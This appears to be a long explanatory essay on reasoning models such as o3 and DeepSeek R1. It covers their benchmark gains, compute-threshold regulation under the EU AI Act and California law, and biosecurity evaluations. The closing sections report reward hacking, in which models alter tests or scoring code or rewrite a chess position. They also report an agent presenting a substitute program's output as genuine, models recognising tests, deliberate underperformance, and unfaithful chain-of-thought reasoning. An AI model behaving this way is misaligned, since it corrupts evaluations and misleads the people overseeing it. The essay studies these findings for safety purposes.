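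The news came too late for the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had finished writing on 5 December. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, added a note before publication in January 2025. He wrote that o3 beat many, though not all, human experts on some of the field's hardest tests, and that he and other experts had until recently thought the ARC-AGI result out of reach. Bengio and colleagues took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate, with possibly "profound implications for AI risks", including cyber and biological attacks and loss of control. The same abilities could also help defenders. But OpenAI had not released the model, and no public information could confirm or rule out major new risks. Bengio concluded that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances before much evidence existed.

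DeepSeek released R1 that same January under the MIT License, an open-source licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, and anyone with enough hardware could download the weights and run it. OpenAI can withdraw o1 or change the filters around it, but DeepSeek can't do either for copies of R1 that other people already hold.

DeepSeek's own service checks conversations against a list of keywords and passes suspicious ones to DeepSeek-V3 for review. In DeepSeek's safety tests, which used 1,120 questions about subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, 8.5% of R1's replies were unsafe with this system and 25.2% without it. V3, the comparable model without reasoning training, gave unsafe replies 17.6% of the time without the system. Anyone who runs a private copy of R1 can leave the system out, and Guo and colleagues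 acknowledge that further training could also weaken the protections inside the model.

Reasoning ability also spread to smaller models. DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, to train six existing models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. In this method, called distillation, the small model learns to imitate the large model's written reasoning and needs no reinforcement learning of its own. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, so by the formula 6ND, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for three passes takes roughly 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the computing used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

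### What drove the gains of 2025

In October 2025, with nine more months of evidence, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) attributed the year's gains mainly to reasoning training and inference compute. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from more than 100 subjects, the best score rose from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. Performance on real software repairs also began to catch up with performance on contest problems. The best models solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by mid-2025.

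The explanation is plausible, but no controlled experiment tested it across the industry, and developers were also training larger models at the time. The comparison between V3 and R1 is better evidence, because R1 scored twice as high on AIME with the same base model.

Much of this progress was on tests with clear answers. In a simulated customer-service office, the best agents of the time completed fewer than 40% of tasks, and in a simulated software company they completed 30% of 175 tasks. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. Such work offers fewer automatic checks to train on. It also depends on tools, which R1 could not use at release.

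### Reasoning or pattern-matching

People who doubt that these models reason argue that the models match a question to patterns in their training data and fail when the pattern no longer fits. Their main evidence comes from two studies. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) reported the complexity limit, and *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) reported the drop in accuracy on rephrased questions.

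Another possible explanation for the complexity limit is that small slips add up, causing sudden failure on larger problems. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A solver that follows the correct method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time finishes 8 disks (255 moves) with probability 77%, 10 disks (1,023 moves) with probability 36%, and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time, although its method never changes. Slips can't explain everything, though, because the models' transcripts also show them settling early on a wrong answer, and other researchers have found correct answers that rest on faulty logic. A training method that rewards only the final result doesn't discourage either.

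The study of rephrased questions was published in October 2024, a month after o1-preview and before o3 and R1. This makes it weak evidence about later models, though it is good evidence that models of that time were brittle.

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, had long argued that language models only retrieve and apply routines they have memorised. After testing o3, he wrote for ARC Prize that older models could not combine what they knew into a new procedure for a new puzzle, but that o3 could, apparently by searching through many possible chains of thought. He still did not consider it a human-like general intelligence, because it failed some very easy puzzles. He also thought that systems like o3 depended on examples of reasoning written by human experts, but R1-Zero, published a month later, learned to reason without such examples.

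DeepSeek's results on a newer test are also evidence against plain memorisation. The base model's training data ended in July 2024, before that year's Chinese national mathematics olympiad, and the competition problems used for reinforcement learning were all from before 2023. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 olympiad, compared with 43.2% for V3. These were still competition problems, so the result does not show how well the ability carries over to unfamiliar kinds of work. Memorisation is a more serious worry for SWE-bench Verified, where one analysis found that models' output overlapped word for word with the benchmark by up to 35%, compared with 18% on similar tests.

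The wording of a chain of thought is weak evidence of how a model reasons. R1's first-person style, with its hesitations and changes of mind, comes partly from examples that DeepSeek wrote to make the model pleasant to use. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and say that it does not demonstrate human-like intelligence.

By late 2026, models had far surpassed the scores that started the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that a Google model scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at 52 cents a puzzle, where o3 had needed thousands of dollars to score 87.5%. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer version in which the solver has to explore unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's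 features for managing long contexts. Whatever one calls the process, it now solves many puzzles that sceptics once cited as beyond language models.

### What reasoning changed about risk

Evaluators usually test a model before release, with the computing they can afford, but a reasoning model can exceed its test result if a later user spends more on computing. The December version of o3 gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 this way, with no change to its weights, so an evaluator who stopped at six attempts would have understated what a richer user could get. The price of a given result also tends to fall, so many more people can afford what was the most expensive performance a year earlier. If a model's weights are open, others can also train it further. Anyone who downloaded R1 could try teaching it to use tools, which Guo and colleagues wrote would not be hard.

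Reasoning also makes long tasks more feasible. If an agent that gets 95% of its steps right starts checking its work and catches four out of five mistakes before they do damage, its effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and it becomes about five times as likely to finish a forty-step task. This helps an accountant's agent find a missing day of sales, but it would also help an attacker carry out a forty-step plan just as much.

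As agents finish longer tasks, people have reason to let them work unsupervised for longer. According to Clare and colleagues, the length of the software tasks that the best systems completed half the time grew within a year from 18 minutes of skilled human work to over two hours. Developers can train agents for such work as they train models for mathematics, by letting an agent take many steps and rewarding it if the result passes a check. DeepSeek's training data already included 8,000 related problems, in which the model had to repair a faulty program. The check was whether the repaired program passed its tests, regardless of how the model got it to pass.

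## 2025: compute thresholds after reasoning models

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in mathematics, although its base model used only a third of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that the shift from larger training runs to more inference compute could break the whole approach of regulating models by training compute. How it would break depends on whether developers use the inference compute at deployment, to answer users' requests, or during training, to help build the next model.

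At deployment, a user can buy better answers from the same weights. Ord cites earlier work on this trade-off, some of it on board games, in which ten times the inference compute often helped as much as three to ten times the pre-training. He turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, each order of magnitude (factor of ten) of extra inference compute counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute comes out at 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from techniques that use more compute per request, and their estimates fit this range fairly well.

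During training, a developer can have a model reason at length, keep the best results and train a new model to produce them directly. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, improved this way. A search program looked ahead by running the network thousands of times, and so played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices, and repeated the cycle over 4.9 million games. Even without search, the final network played at about the level of a human professional, and with search it played far better than any human. Ord thinks it unclear whether language models can improve the same way, since the process might stall early or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

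Compute used during training counts towards a training threshold, so Ord worries more about secrecy here. He wrote that EU oversight starts only at deployment, which would let a company build much stronger models in-house without outsiders knowing, but this now looks overstated. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the AI Act. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treats a model as on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. It is less clear whether this covers a model used only to help train its successor.

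### Trading training for inference

Ansari (2026) gives a simpler example in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern inference. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ when the model can sample repeatedly, reason for longer or combine several answers. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Under Ord's rule, the smaller model would need roughly 2/0.7 ≈ 2.9 orders of magnitude more inference to make up the two orders of magnitude in training, or about 720 times as much.

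Suppose the larger model has a trillion parameters, the smaller one has 100 billion, and an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter.

| | Larger model, single pass | Smaller model, 720 times the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 720,000 |
| Compute per answer (FLOP) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

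The smaller model takes 9.9 × 10²⁵ fewer FLOP to train but uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ more per answer, so it uses less compute overall until it has given about 700 million answers. A company with a popular chatbot would do better to train the larger model. Someone who wants only a thousand very good answers would need 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for them, about 0.014% of what it took to train the smaller model. Using 720,000 tokens per answer is plausible, since o3 used far more per ARC-AGI puzzle at its more expensive setting.

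Ansari also compared how the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and an emerging British code treat inference, and found that none of them attaches a duty to it. Only the AI Act is binding law, since Trump had revoked the order and the British code has no statutory force. For the Act, the finding concerns only what triggers a provider's duties. Once a model counts as having systemic risk, its provider has to assess and reduce the risks, including those from heavy inference, for as long as the model is in use. The gap therefore affects only models that never reach the trigger.

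### How much of the threshold survives

The main limit on Ord's argument, as he acknowledges, is that many techniques for using extra inference reach a plateau. A model of GPT-4's generation given 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. Old models below the threshold are therefore unlikely to become dangerous just because someone runs them with more compute. This is less certain for newer models. Ord points out that o3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau.

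Inference cost is another limit. If each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the chips that trained a model can run only 1% as many copies of it at once, so its effects arrive more slowly. Someone who steals the weights still has to pay for every answer. Ord expects open-weight models to become less dangerous for the same reason. High inference costs protect against widespread misuse better than against a few well-funded users with a few important tasks, and this protection weakens as prices fall, as they did steeply on ARC-AGI-1.

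Defenders of thresholds can also reply that a threshold was only meant as a first filter. Ansari accepts this, calling thresholds necessary but insufficient. Ord wrote when press reports suggested that larger pre-training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, but developers kept building bigger models in 2025. As long as the leading models come from very large runs, the filter will catch them. It is more likely to miss models that follow some months later with less training and better reasoning, as R1 did.

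### What counts as training compute

The European Commission had to decide how much of a reasoning model's training counts toward the compute total, and did so in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), two weeks before providers' duties began. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In the guidelines, the Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but keeps it because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

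As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment:

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Tests and simulated attacks that do not improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
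| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a parent model used in distillation |
| | Training separate models that only supply rewards |
| | Experiments that only teach the developers something |

Reinforcement learning updates the weights, so it counts. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count.

R1-Zero shows how much difference this makes. Besides the formula 6ND, the Commission accepts an estimate from hardware: the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieved. For DeepSeek's 512 chips and 198 hours, with the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission uses in one of its own examples, this gives

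C ≈ 512 × 712,800 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero much better at mathematics would add about 5% to the base model's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴, roughly a third of the threshold. The Commission also lets providers' estimates be off by as much as 30%, which is several times more than that addition. So the counting rule closes a loophole in principle but hardly matters for a model like R1. It would matter for a developer that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

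The exception for distillation probably matters more. The compute used to train R1 does not count toward a small model that learns from R1's written reasoning. If a developer climbed Ord's ladder by distilling a new model at each step, the compute used to train the earlier models would seem not to count toward the final total, although the compute used to generate the private data still would.

The Commission treats everything a provider does after a large pre-training run as work on the same model, so on this reading DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are one model and their training compute is added together. Another company that trains the model further becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original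 training compute.

For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the R1-Zero run used about a sixth of that. An outside company that had turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero would therefore have stayed below the threshold, despite achieving one of the largest published improvements in mathematical performance. It would have crossed the threshold if it could neither learn nor estimate the original compute, because the Commission then substitutes a third of a fixed figure, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others. A third of 10²³ is much less than the R1-Zero run used. The Commission says that few modifications may reach a third at present and that it may revise the rule. Since the fraction is only indicative, the Commission could also argue that a much smaller run had changed a model's capabilities significantly.

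California counts training compute in a similar way. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by postponing reasoning training until after the first release. But R1-Zero's total is about 3.5% of the Californian threshold, and the count excludes the compute used to answer users' queries.

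### Finding the models below the line

Under Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk regardless of its training compute, and on the Commission's reading its provider must comply as soon as the model reaches that standard. However, unless the Commission adopts further benchmarks, a provider must notify it only when a model crosses the compute threshold, or the one-third threshold for modified models. The provider of a small but highly capable model may therefore have the full set of duties without being required to notify the Commission.

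The Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII if it notices the model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a definite cutoff. He thought regulators were also relying on having only a handful of leading companies to watch. If reasoning lets many more companies reach the frontier, monitoring them becomes harder, particularly for the AI Office's small evaluation unit.

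### Alternatives to a training threshold

A legislature could instead set a threshold for inference compute, or for training and inference compute combined. Inference now contributes more to capability than it used to, and the cloud companies that rent out chips for training also serve much of the inference. Ord objects that an inference threshold would depend on what each user does with a model, whereas a training threshold identifies the dangerous models themselves. As a compromise, he suggests that the law cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This would have covered R1, but it would also cover many more developers, and officials would have to decide what counts as such training.

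Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, finds further problems with inference limits. The returns to inference vary with the task and the method, and researchers understand them much less well than the returns to training. Several people can run the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other, which raises the chance that one run succeeds or goes badly wrong. An agent can store a result and reuse it later, so it isn't clear where one run ends. If an agent keeps learning from its own reasoning, training and inference are no longer distinct.

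Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules on it, and finds that commercial technology for fifteen of them is already in use. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can strip out controls built into a model. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement; a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

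Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take without a human. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry a very low risk, a regulator could allow T actions in a row, after which the agent would have to stop or consult a person. Only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, would need to count, so the limit would not restrict how long the agent reasons. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

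An agent's actions are easier to observe than the state of the world around it, and this rule would work however the developer had trained the model. But the number of actions is a crude measure, because a single command can start a program that does thousands of things, and developers would define for themselves what an action is. The reasoning from T − 1 to T is also only as reliable as the evidence at each stage, and a regulator who applied it repeatedly could go from ten steps to ten thousand without seeing a reason to stop. In the accounting example, a limit of 50 actions per agent would permit all five agents, although together they take 180 steps. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents jointly, but has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. He proposes the rule mainly to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and accepts that it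 would slow the spread of autonomous agents.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, since they can show directly whether a model finds software flaws or helps with a dangerous synthesis. They also detect improvements from any source, including better data and scaffolds. For a reasoning model, though, the result depends on how much inference compute the evaluator uses, so a rule would have to set an inference budget as well as a passing score. Tests are also expensive, and Caputo asks whether every general-purpose model would need one. Regulators can easily use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, so the two work better together than either does alone. The threshold should be low enough to include models like R1, because testing a model unnecessarily does less harm than missing one that needed a test.

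A legislature can also look at the developer's size. SB 53 defines "large frontier developers" as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Revenue is easy to check and doesn't depend on how a company trains its models, and rich companies can best afford compliance. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small firm can release a very capable model for anyone to download. California adds the revenue test to the compute threshold to narrow its law, so the test doesn't bring in models below that threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the figure from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation.

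### Has the EU threshold changed?

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The July amendment of the AI Act did not change the threshold, and a copy of Article 51 at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10²⁵ in early September 2026. Whether the threshold stayed the same until December is unconfirmed.

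Critics of the threshold disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, which is a reason to raise it if the heaviest duties are meant for a few leading models. Reasoning models, however, are a reason to lower it. Raising it to 10²⁶ would drop the presumption for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, which few people still count among the most advanced models. But it would let a developer train a new reasoning model with nearly thirty times R1's compute before having to notify anyone.

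## 2025: the first safety findings on reasoning models

Regulators use compute thresholds to choose which models to examine more closely. In 2025, developers and outside researchers examined reasoning models and published the first substantial findings on their safety. Some studies measured whether a model could help a beginner make a biological or chemical weapon. Others found models cheating on their tasks, recognising when they were being tested, or omitting information from their written reasoning. Nearly all of this evidence came from written questions and staged scenarios, and researchers still disagree about how far it applies in other settings.

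### Why help with failed experiments matters

Many facts about dangerous pathogens and poisons were on the internet long before language models, but making a weapon is still hard. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the work demands a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has at least one bottleneck. After consulting biosecurity specialists, the company concluded that models could add to the danger mostly by helping with long processes over many exchanges. Its safeguards therefore aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent.

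Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between a reference book and an adviser. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 60% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A reference book that makes one step certain raises this to about 1%. An adviser who can work out what went wrong and rescue half the failures at every step raises the success rate per step to 80% and the chance of finishing to about 11%. Real beginners can repeat a failed step, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but each repeat uses time and materials.

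Reasoning models suit this adviser's job better than older chatbots do. Diagnosing a failed experiment is much like finding the fault in the accounting program, because both require listing the possible causes and checking each against the evidence. The diagnosis also draws on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues conclude that models can now supply some of this knowledge.

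The Virology Capabilities Test measures this skill with questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a later model. Of these, 172 require an image. Experts scored 21.1% on the other 107, which shows how specialised the questions are. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts, but a model could beat most experts on a test this hard and still get more than half the answers wrong.

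Other tests gave a less uniform picture. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines a reasoning model from the same family as o3 with a web browser and a command line. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with it, compares a version trained not to refuse requests with human experts:

| Test | Human experts | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology problems, some with images | 40% on average | Above the experts, but no better than earlier models |
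| 108 faulty laboratory protocols to correct in a written answer | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both figures, but the best of the models tested |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% at the 80th percentile, consensus 80% | Between the two figures |

Relative to experts, the models did worst when they had to write the correction themselves, the task closest to what a person in a laboratory would need. Anthropic's results were similarly uneven. The company reported that Claude Opus 4, its leading model of May 2025, reached or exceeded the human baseline on three of four public tests of laboratory skills but fell well short on interpreting scientific figures.

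### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy requires these protections, called AI Safety Level 3, once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had judged its previous model to be safely below that level. Opus 4 performed clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Because the tests become harder to interpret as a model nears the threshold, determining whether Opus 4 had reached it would have taken longer than the company was willing to wait.

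Anthropic also wanted practice in running the safeguards before they became necessary, and kept open the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The main safeguard is a set of filters, which are separate language models that check requests and replies in real time and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Staff also analyse conversations afterwards, and the company pays researchers who report weaknesses. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. The filters sometimes block legitimate biologists, so vetted organisations can apply for exemptions.

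OpenAI made a similar decision in July. It treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the grade for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. OpenAI had rated o1 one grade lower the year before. It explained that its recent models had already been close to the "High" threshold, and that a series of small improvements could together push a model over it. OpenAI then took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning under the company's own policy.

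OpenAI invited seven outside experts, who each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent. They saw the largest gains for graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and could judge the answers. A beginner would still need practical skills, and the model gave some wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the agent did about as well as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many publications. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5, so the agent's tools seem to have helped in a way that reasoning alone had not.

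The precaution was sensible, because an unnecessary filter only inconveniences some biologists, while leaving out a necessary one could contribute to a catastrophe. But "we could not rule it out" is a weak finding, because a company with poor tests can rule out very little, and one that wants to avoid the expense of filters can choose a test its model fails. In both cases the developer also set the threshold and judged the result. The filters, like DeepSeek's for R1, work only on copies that the developer runs itself.

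### A trial in a real laboratory

Written tests don't measure whether a beginner can turn a model's advice into a working experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

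Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five harmless tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring liquids accurately, growing cells and assembling DNA. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did. The difference is too small to show whether models helped or hurt. The data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its level without them or raising it 2.6-fold.

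Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

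The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rates that occurred, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect many people expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

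The participants' records suggest why the models' high scores on virology questions did not translate into finished experiments. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and participants who used them more did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy culture looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to trust them somewhat less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

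By contrast, Bengio and colleagues cite earlier research published by Anthropic in which models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on harmless stand-ins for steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. Both results can be right if models improve a person's plans more than their work with cells and liquids. Hong and colleagues also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which are important obstacles.

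The trial's models date from mid-2025, and its report warns against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and an agent that operates specialised software could make some of the work easier for a beginner. A developer can run written tests on a new model in a few days, whereas this trial took a summer and its results came out six months later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 still used the Virology Capabilities Test, which it described as a measure of practical knowledge, and a similar test on human pathogens. Even a high score on either test does not answer the question the Massachusetts trial raised about beginners in a laboratory.

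### How training on checkable answers can teach cheating

The year's other findings concerned the models' own behaviour. The first was a side effect of how developers train models to reason. A program checks the model's answers and gives the same reward whether the model solves the problem or passes the check by reward hacking.

Suppose the accounting program's tests check its totals for January and April against known figures. An agent can pass them by correcting the faulty comparison, or by adding a line that returns the known figures for those two months, which leaves every other month wrong. If the agent takes the shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and every training question has a similar loophole, then a training step with DeepSeek's settings of 32 questions and 16 answers each would contain about five such answers. On a question where the other 15 answers all fail, the shortcut gets the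 largest possible advantage, +3.87, and the algorithm makes it more likely. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on hard questions, where few genuine solutions compete with it.

By mid-2025, evaluators were seeing this behaviour in finished models. METR, an American organisation that studies how well AI systems work on their own, gives models long tasks in software development and AI research. It first tries the tasks on people and agents to make sure the instructions are clear and cheating is difficult. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) nevertheless describes models from several developers that tried, often successfully, to get impossibly high scores. According to METR, some changed the tests or the scoring code, and others obtained an existing solution that the task used to check their work.

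When METR asked the models about such strategies, the models rejected them and showed that they knew users would not want them. METR concluded that the models were misaligned with the user's goals rather than confused about the instructions. A less dramatic explanation is that developers train a model to give agreeable answers in conversation and to pass tests in programming, and nothing in that training makes the two habits consistent. Under either explanation, telling a model not to cheat offers limited protection.

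How often it happens depends heavily on the task and the model. In one experiment, researchers had models play chess against a much stronger program and gave them access to the files that stored the game. o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games and R1 in 8%. o3 could hardly have won otherwise, so its high rate is a poor guide to ordinary office work.

Cheating makes evaluation scores hard to interpret. A model that gets a high score by changing the scoring code exposes a flaw in the test but may show very little about its ability at the task. The test can also miss a dangerous ability if the model takes a shortcut instead of doing the work. SecureBio found a related problem with ChatGPT agent. After failing to install a scientific design program, the agent wrote its own substitute and presented the substitute's output as the real program's, which would have misled anyone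 who read only the final report.

Human graders don't fully solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made models better at persuading people that the answers were right, but did not make more of the answers right. Developers can close loopholes and penalise cheating when they find it, and early results show that this reduces cheating. It doesn't eliminate cheating, though, and penalties can also teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

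### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it will afterwards. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, puts this in doubt. When researchers have shown models records of conversations, some from tests and some from ordinary use, the models have been good at telling which are which. Researchers can also search a reasoning model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Bengio and colleagues reproduce passages in which o3, given a set of nonsensical tasks, wrote that this might be a test of whether it would falsely mark them complete.

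A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that evaluation awareness rose during training. The cause is still uncertain. Reasoning training may make a model better at working out what kind of situation it is in, an ability that also helps make it useful.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could distort a result. Let r be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test, s the rate when it does, and q the share of tests it recognises. The evaluator then measures

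(1 − q)r + qs

Suppose a model recognises 20% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. The evaluator finds misbehaviour in 8% of all tests instead of 10%, an error of a fifth, which is tolerable for many purposes. But a model won't recognise all tests equally often. If it recognises 90% of the elaborate scenarios that evaluators build to look for the most serious behaviour, the measured rate there falls to 1%. Evaluators who use the chain of thought to count recognised tests may also undercount them, since a model can respond to signs of a test without writing anything about them.

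The distortion arises only if the model acts differently when it recognises a test, and experiments show that it can. Some models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their release. Bengio and colleagues noted in their October 2025 update that there were only a few such demonstrations, all under particular laboratory conditions. In the 2026 edition, they reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

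Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, building them from records of real use, or continuing to monitor a model after its release. Realistic tests of agents are harder to build because they need convincing systems for the agent to work on. A model might also mistake a real system for a test and do things there that it would otherwise avoid, so a better ability to tell the two apart could prevent some harm.

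### Reading a model's reasoning

Evaluators can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, which they couldn't do with models that answered at once. A person or a second model may find a plan to change the tests, or an acknowledgment that the user wouldn't approve, before the final answer shows any sign of a problem. Much of what researchers know about reward hacking and evaluation awareness comes from such passages. When an agent writes 40,000 tokens with no person watching, an automated monitor may be the only practical way to follow its reasoning as it works.

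The method depends on the text containing the considerations that produced the answer. To check this, researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as the answer that a person had supposedly given. When the hint changed a model's answer, they looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critical review of this research by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), reports that the chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of these cases, but elsewhere gives 20–30% as the share in which it did not. The first version fits better with the hint study's conclusion that the written reasoning is not a faithful record of what determines the answer.

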